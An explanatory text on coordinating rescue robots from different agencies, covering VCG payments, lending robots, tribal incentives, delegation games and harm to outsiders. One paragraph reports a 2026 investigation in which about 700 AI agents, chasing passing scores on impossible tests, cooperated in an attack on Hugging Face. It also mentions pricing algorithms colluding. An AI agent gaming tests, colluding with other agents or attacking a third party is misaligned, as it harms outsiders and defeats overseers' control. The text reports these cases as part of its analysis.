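This is promising evidence that robots help medics find people. It doesn't show that twice as many people would survive, because finding someone is only the first step, and some of the people the medics missed may not have needed urgent treatment. Some of the advantage may also come from the robots' ten-minute head start.

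According to UA.News, people steered RoboScout's robots for almost 40% of each run, just within the limit for the bonus, although the robots could work autonomously. The bonus was the same for any team that qualified, so a team whose operators steered better than its software had good reason to use nearly all the manual time allowed. The rules required the software to assess the casualties without human help on every course, so operators could control only where the robots went and where they pointed their sensors.

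Jeremy Pamplin, who managed the programme for DARPA, said that the teams' models still need to be tested on data from real trauma patients, because they were trained mostly in simulations. An actor with fake blood may look much like a real casualty to a camera, but the actor's pulse and breathing don't change as they would in someone bleeding to death. A robot could therefore do well in the competition and still put real patients in the wrong order.

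## Teams with several owners, and people outside the team

In most of the examples so far, one operator chose every robot's payoffs. After a large disaster, several agencies may send robots, and each agency may care mainly about its own district. Their robots then have to work together without sharing a goal.

### Which district comes first

Suppose a northern and a southern agency each send one robot. A robot achieves little alone in the heavy rubble, so the two should work as a pair, first in one district and then in the other. Some people will die while they wait. Each agency counts only the people rescued in its own district. The table lists the northern agency's payoff first.

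| | Southern robot starts in the north | Southern robot starts in the south |
|---|---|---|
| **Northern robot starts in the north** | 7, 2 (9 saved) | 2, 1 (3 saved) |
| **Northern robot starts in the south** | 2, 1 (3 saved) | 3, 5 (8 saved) |

Starting together in the north and starting together in the south are both equilibria. The agencies disagree about which is better, and if each insists on its own district, the robots save only three people. Robots that counted everyone would start in the north, where they would save nine people instead of eight.

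A coordinator could ask each agency how many people it would save under each order, then choose the order with the highest total. But suppose only the southern agency knows how many people the robots could save in the south. If it reports that starting in the south would save seven people there, when the true number is five, the reported totals are 10 for starting in the south and 9 for starting in the north. The robots then start in the south, where three more people survive, while four fewer survive in the north. Teammates with a common payoff have no reason to lie like this.

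### Charging each agency for what the others lose

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism is a payment rule from economics that removes the incentive to lie. *Quantized VCG Mechanisms for Polymatroid Environments* (2019) describes a coordinator that asks all participants to report their payoffs and picks the plan with the highest reported total. Each participant then pays the amount by which its absence would make the others better off. In this example, an agency's "absence" means that the coordinator ignores its reported payoffs but can still use its robot.

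Suppose for now that the agencies pay in units worth one rescue each. If both report honestly, the robots start in the north. Without the northern agency, they would start in the south and save five people there instead of two, so the northern agency pays the difference, 3. Without the southern agency, they would still start in the north, so the southern agency pays nothing. After payments, the northern agency has a net benefit of 7 − 3 = 4 and the southern agency has 2.

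If the southern agency reports seven instead of five, it gets its five rescues but has to pay for the four that the north loses. Lying therefore leaves it with 1 instead of 2.

The same reasoning works for any number of agencies. Let vᵢ(x) be agency i's payoff under plan x, W₋ᵢ(x) the others' reported total under that plan, and H₋ᵢ the highest reported total the others could have if agency i were absent. After its payment, agency i has

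vᵢ(x) − [H₋ᵢ − W₋ᵢ(x)] = [vᵢ(x) + W₋ᵢ(x)] − H₋ᵢ.

Its report can't change H₋ᵢ, so it wants the coordinator to choose the plan with the highest total, and an honest report makes the coordinator do that. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the theorem that every VCG mechanism makes honesty a best choice. The algebra is the same as for difference rewards, which the designer of a single team can program into the robots. Separate owners have to pay money instead.

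### Why such payments are hard to use in an emergency

The agencies have to put a monetary value on rescues, and their values may differ. Suppose the northern agency would pay $50,000 for one more rescue and the southern agency, which has a larger budget, would pay $200,000. Starting in the north is worth $750,000 to the two agencies together, and starting in the south is worth $1.15 million. If both agencies report their values honestly, the robots start in the south, and one more person dies than if they had started in the north.

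The coordinator could instead charge every agency $100,000 per rescue lost. But the southern agency would then gain by lying, because it would pay $400,000 for three extra rescues that it values at $600,000.

The coordinator also has to decide where the payments go. According to *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (2022), the VCG mechanism never makes a loss but can produce large surpluses. If the coordinator passed the northern agency's payment on to the southern agency, the southern agency could raise that payment from 3 to 3.9 by reporting 5.9 expected rescues instead of 5, and the robots would still start in the north. *SPARCAS* (2019), which uses VCG payments to decide which robots go first at a crossing, avoids this by giving the money to robots that aren't at that crossing, but two agencies on their own have no such third party.

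According to the same tutorial on control engineering, nobody loses by taking part, but this depends on what an agency could do by itself. If the northern robot could save five people alone in the north, its agency would do better to stay out than to join and end up with four. The robots would then save six people separately instead of nine together.

Calculating the payments also takes time. N participants require N + 1 optimisation problems, one for the plan itself and one with each participant left out (*Harnessing Individual Motivation for Collective Efficiency*, 2026). With ten agencies, that means solving 11 planning problems, each of which may be hard. Shortcuts can undermine the payment rule, because mechanisms based on VCG are not necessarily truthful (*Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, 2011). If a quick method misses the best plan, an agency can gain by sending a false report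 that steers the method towards that plan. Several agencies might do this at once, each guessing what the others will report.

Agencies would therefore do better to agree on such a scheme and set aside a budget for it before a disaster. Even then, it might be hard to defend billing the district that has the most people trapped under rubble.

### Lending robots between teams

Agencies that already accept a joint objective can share robots without payments. Karam, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Allocation with Multi-Team Collaboration Based on Hamilton's Rule*, give each team k a weight wₖ for the importance of its mission. Team i hands a robot to team j if

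(wⱼ/wᵢ) × Bⱼ > Cᵢ,

where Bⱼ is what team j gains from one more robot and Cᵢ is what team i loses by giving one up. The relative importance of the missions takes the place of genetic relatedness in Hamilton's rule.

Suppose the northern team's third robot adds one rescue there but would add three as the southern team's second robot. With equal weights, the northern team lends the robot. If the northern mission has four times the weight, the three southern rescues count as 0.75 of a northern rescue, so the robot stays.

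If a team could lend robots to several others, it chooses the transfer that raises the weighted total most, and a borrower chooses among lenders the same way. The teams repeat this until no permitted transfer raises the total. Karam and colleagues claim that the teams always reach the best allocation this way, assuming that the robots are identical and that extra robots always help, with diminishing returns.

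This is right if every team can lend to every other. But their model also covers teams that can exchange robots only with certain neighbours, and there the claim can fail. Suppose three equally important teams work in a row:

- The western team's last robot adds two rescues.
- The middle team's last robot adds five, and another would add one.
- Another robot in the east would add four.

The western team won't lend to the middle team, because the transfer would gain one rescue and lose two. The middle team won't lend to the eastern team, because that would gain four and lose five. If both transfers happened together, total rescues would rise by two.

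Karam and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, in which four teams shared 16 robots that had to spread out over their areas. When the missions were equally important, the team with the largest area to cover got the most robots. When the areas were identical and the weights were 1, 2, 6 and 20, teams with higher weights got more robots. The weighted total rose until the transfers stopped, but this is weak evidence for the method because it only makes transfers that raise the total. *Learning Altruistic Collaboration in Heterogeneous Multi-Team Systems* (2026) extends the approach to teams with different kinds of robots and includes the cost of moving them.

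A self-interested owner has no reason to follow the lending rule. The lender loses a rescue and gets nothing back, and a borrower can get a robot by exaggerating how much it needs one. The rule therefore suits agencies that have agreed on the weights and trust each other's estimates.

### When loyalty to one's own group makes things worse

Suppose each agency owns several robots and programs them all to maximise the agency's own total. Han, Soloviev and Wang (2019), in *The Impact of Tribalism on Social Welfare*, call such agents tribal, and show that their worst cases can be worse than those of both self-interested agents and agents concerned for everyone.

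The table gives the price of anarchy, which here is either the worst equilibrium's delay divided by the lowest possible delay, or the best total payoff divided by the worst equilibrium's total payoff. Higher values are worse in every row.

| Type of game | Self-interested agents | Tribal agents | Agents that count everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Routes with linear delays** | 2.5 | 4 | 3 |
| **Choosing one of two social groups** | 2 | 3 | 2 |
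| **Dividing effort among partners, additive rewards** | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Dividing effort among partners, convex rewards** | 2 | 4 | 2 |

A small rescue shows how this happens. A northern digging robot can work with a southern robot, and together they would rescue four people, or with another northern robot, and together they would rescue three. Partners split the credit equally. A self-interested digger compares 2 with 1.5 and joins the southern robot. A digger that counts everyone compares 4 with 3 and does the same. A tribal digger compares the northern agency's credit, which is 2 with the southern robot and 3 with the northern one. It joins the northern robot, and one fewer person survives. (Han and colleagues use a similar example in which the tribal agent is indifferent.)

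Routing has the same problem. Suppose crossing a bridge takes 4 minutes times the number of ambulances on it, and a tunnel takes 2 minutes times the number in it. Each route has one northern and one southern ambulance, so each bridge trip takes 8 minutes, each tunnel trip takes 4, and the four trips total 24. If the northern ambulance on the bridge switched to the tunnel, its own trip would fall to 6 minutes and the total to 22. But the other northern ambulance's trip would rise from 4 minutes to 6, so the northern agency's total would stay at 12. A driver who counted only their own time would switch, as would one who counted everyone's, but a tribal driver, who counts only their agency's time, has no reason to.

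These results are for worst cases, and Han and colleagues suspect that in some other games tribal agents do no worse than self-interested ones. They mostly assume that members of a group can't change their actions together, but in the games about dividing effort, bad equilibria can survive even when whole groups can do so. Radke and colleagues found in experiments that agents learned better when small teams shared rewards. This is consistent with the worst-case results, because the experiments measured what agents learned in practice, which may be much better than the worst equilibrium.

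### Delegation games

An agency leaves many decisions to its robots, so its results depend on how well they serve it and how well they work with other agencies' robots. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, model this with pairs, each made up of a principal (a person or organisation) and an agent (the machine to which it hands its decisions).

In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway worth 6 and a seaside road worth 2. If both take the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the seaside road. The payoffs are almost the same as in the two-site example with equal shares, and both cars take the motorway. If a passenger would have preferred the sea, that car has a control problem. If both passengers prefer the motorway, the cars have a cooperation problem, because each does what its passenger wants and together they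 cause a traffic jam.

Sourbut and colleagues measure control and cooperation with four numbers between 0 and 1.

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| **Individual alignment** | An agent's payoffs with its principal's. It is 1 if they rank all outcomes and gambles the same way and 0 if they rank them in opposite ways. |
| **Individual capability** | An agent's result with the best and worst it could have got, given what the others did. It is 1 for a best response. |
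| **Collective alignment** | The agents' payoffs with the group's total. It is 1 if all the agents have the same preferences. |
| **Collective capability** | The agents' total with the worst equilibrium and the best outcome. For agents that make no individual mistakes, it is the share of that gap they close. |

The researchers calculate individual alignment by shifting and rescaling both sets of payoffs so that only preferences matter, then subtracting half the distance between the two sets from 1. If an agency values three plans at 0, 1 and 2, and its robot values them at 0, 2 and 1, the alignment is 0.5 with the scaling used in their experiments.

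With the same scaling, collective alignment in the two-site example is 1 when each robot's payoff is the team total, about 0.24 under equal shares, and 0 when each robot's payoff is its own rescues minus the other's. Under equal shares, collective capability is 0 if both robots go to site A and 1 if they split up anyway.

The main result limits how much the principals can lose. In the simplest case, each agent's payoffs are on the same scale as its principal's, and

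L ≤ M + (w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC)(w\* − w₀).

Here L is how far the principals' average payoff falls short of the best possible. M grows as individual alignment falls, and is 0 when every agent is fully aligned with its principal. CC is collective capability, w\* is the agents' best average payoff, and w₀ is their average in the worst equilibrium. wₑ is their worst average when they make mistakes as large as their individual capabilities allow.

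Suppose each robot in the two-site example belongs to a different agency that wants credit for rescues under equal shares. The robots serve their agencies perfectly, so M is 0 and wₑ equals w₀. The worst equilibrium gives an average of 3 and the best plan an average of 4, so the loss is at most 1 − CC. If the robots can't cooperate at all, the agencies lose up to one rescue each, even though neither agency has a control problem.

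Collective alignment separately limits how far the best joint plan can fall short of giving every principal its favourite outcome. The cars can reach an average of at most 4, although each passenger would like 6.

Even perfect control and perfect cooperation don't guarantee the highest total for the principals. Suppose the southern robot counts ten points per rescue in the south, while the northern robot counts one per rescue in the north. Each is still perfectly aligned with its agency, but the change of units reverses the ranking, as it did for the town and the village. Their combined score is 27 for starting in the north and 53 for starting in the south, so they start in the south and save eight people instead of nine. Sourbut and colleagues prove that such a result is still Pareto-optimal for the principals. For it to maximise their total as well, the agents' payoffs must weight the principals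 in the same proportions as that total does.

In experiments with small random games, the principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which Sourbut and colleagues attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. They also found alignment easier than capability to estimate from observed choices. The model gives each principal exactly one agent, so it doesn't directly cover an agency with a fleet.

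### Almost the same goal

Even small differences between the agencies can ruin the result, as an example in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) shows. Adapted to a rescue, the example has two agencies each clear half of a road to a quality between 0 and 7, and the road is only as good as its worse half. Each agency's payoff is the quality of the road, plus 4 if it did less than the other agency or 2 if they did the same. The bonus might reflect savings on fuel.

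If both choose 7, each gets 9. If one agency drops to 6, it gets 6 + 4 = 10, and the other then does best by dropping to 5, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each gets 2 and nobody can use the road. With more levels of quality, the bonus can be arbitrarily small compared with the range, and the agencies still end up at 0.

Agencies can sometimes avoid such outcomes by making their commitments depend on each other. Suppose a robot can save two people from each district at a shared hospital, or three from its own district at home. If both robots go to the hospital, each agency gets 4, and if both stay at home, each gets 3. A robot that stays at home while the other goes to the hospital earns its agency 5 and leaves the other with 2. Each agency therefore keeps its robot at home unless it can promise to send it on condition that the other does the same. (Conitzer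 and Oesterheld use the same payoffs per dollar for two charitable funds.)

Robots can make this kind of promise if they can read each other's programs. One program that Conitzer and Oesterheld describe cooperates with 1% probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. Two robots running it always go to the hospital, because eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates and all the others copy it. If one agency switched its robot to a program that always stays at home, it would get 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 5 = 3.02 on average, less than the 4 it gets when both robots go to the hospital. In practice, each agency would also have to check that the other's robot was really running the published program.

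### People outside the team

Payments, lending and delegation games count only those who take part. Suppose two robots are pumping water out of a flooded basement into a canal. If both pump, they save eight people in the basement, but the canal overflows and three people downstream drown. If only one pumps, it saves six and the canal holds. A team that counts only the people in the basement runs both pumps. Counting everyone, eight people survive if both robots pump and nine if only one does, so poor coordination could save a life if it left only one robot pumping.

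The harm can also be deliberate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face. The attack grew out of a shared aim of getting passing scores on impossible test tasks. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group, so they were cooperating with each other while harming an outsider.

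Conitzer and Oesterheld mention a more ordinary case of unwelcome cooperation. Firms increasingly let algorithms set their prices, and the algorithms may collude. Suppose two competing companies would each charge $10,000 to hire out a rescue robot. If their algorithms settle on $30,000 instead, both companies gain, but a city with a fixed budget can hire only a third as many robots.

Designers can add outsiders to the team payoff, which would stop the second pump, but they need to know that people live downstream and estimate how many would drown. They can also set a fixed limit, such as a maximum water level in the canal. A limit doesn't require a headcount, but if nobody lived downstream, it would leave two people in the basement to die for no benefit. An alarm that goes off when people are in danger would allow a more flexible rule, if it were reliable.

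### Mixed motives or a common goal

Researchers disagree about how much attention conflicting goals deserve. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that AI agents increasingly deal with other agents as well as a single user, and that their interactions are shifting from mostly cooperative to mixed-motive. It warns that even aligned agents could fail to cooperate, with catastrophic results. Sourbut and colleagues object that most research assumes either that all agents share an objective or that one principal has one agent, which they call increasingly unrealistic.

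Robot builders usually have good reason to assume a common goal. One owner programs the whole team, so the owner doesn't need payments to make the robots honest. Poor sensors and unreliable radios already make it hard to find a good joint plan, and conflicts of interest would make it harder.

The assumption that all robots share a goal becomes risky when agencies pool their fleets. Each fleet may pass its own tests, and conflicts may appear only when the fleets work together. A joint command that sets every robot's payoff would restore the common goal, but each agency would have to give up control of its robots during the operation. If the agencies won't agree to that, they need rules for lending robots, setting priorities and reporting honestly more urgently than they need a better planner.

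AI agents' behaviour is harder to predict when their owners' goals conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation cautions against relying on simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma, because current language models react strongly to how a problem is worded and have probably seen these games in training. It proposes testing separate properties instead, such as impartiality, which means not favouring some partners over others for irrelevant reasons. In a joint exercise, for example, agencies could send a robot identical requests from its own fleet and from another, and compare how often it helps each.
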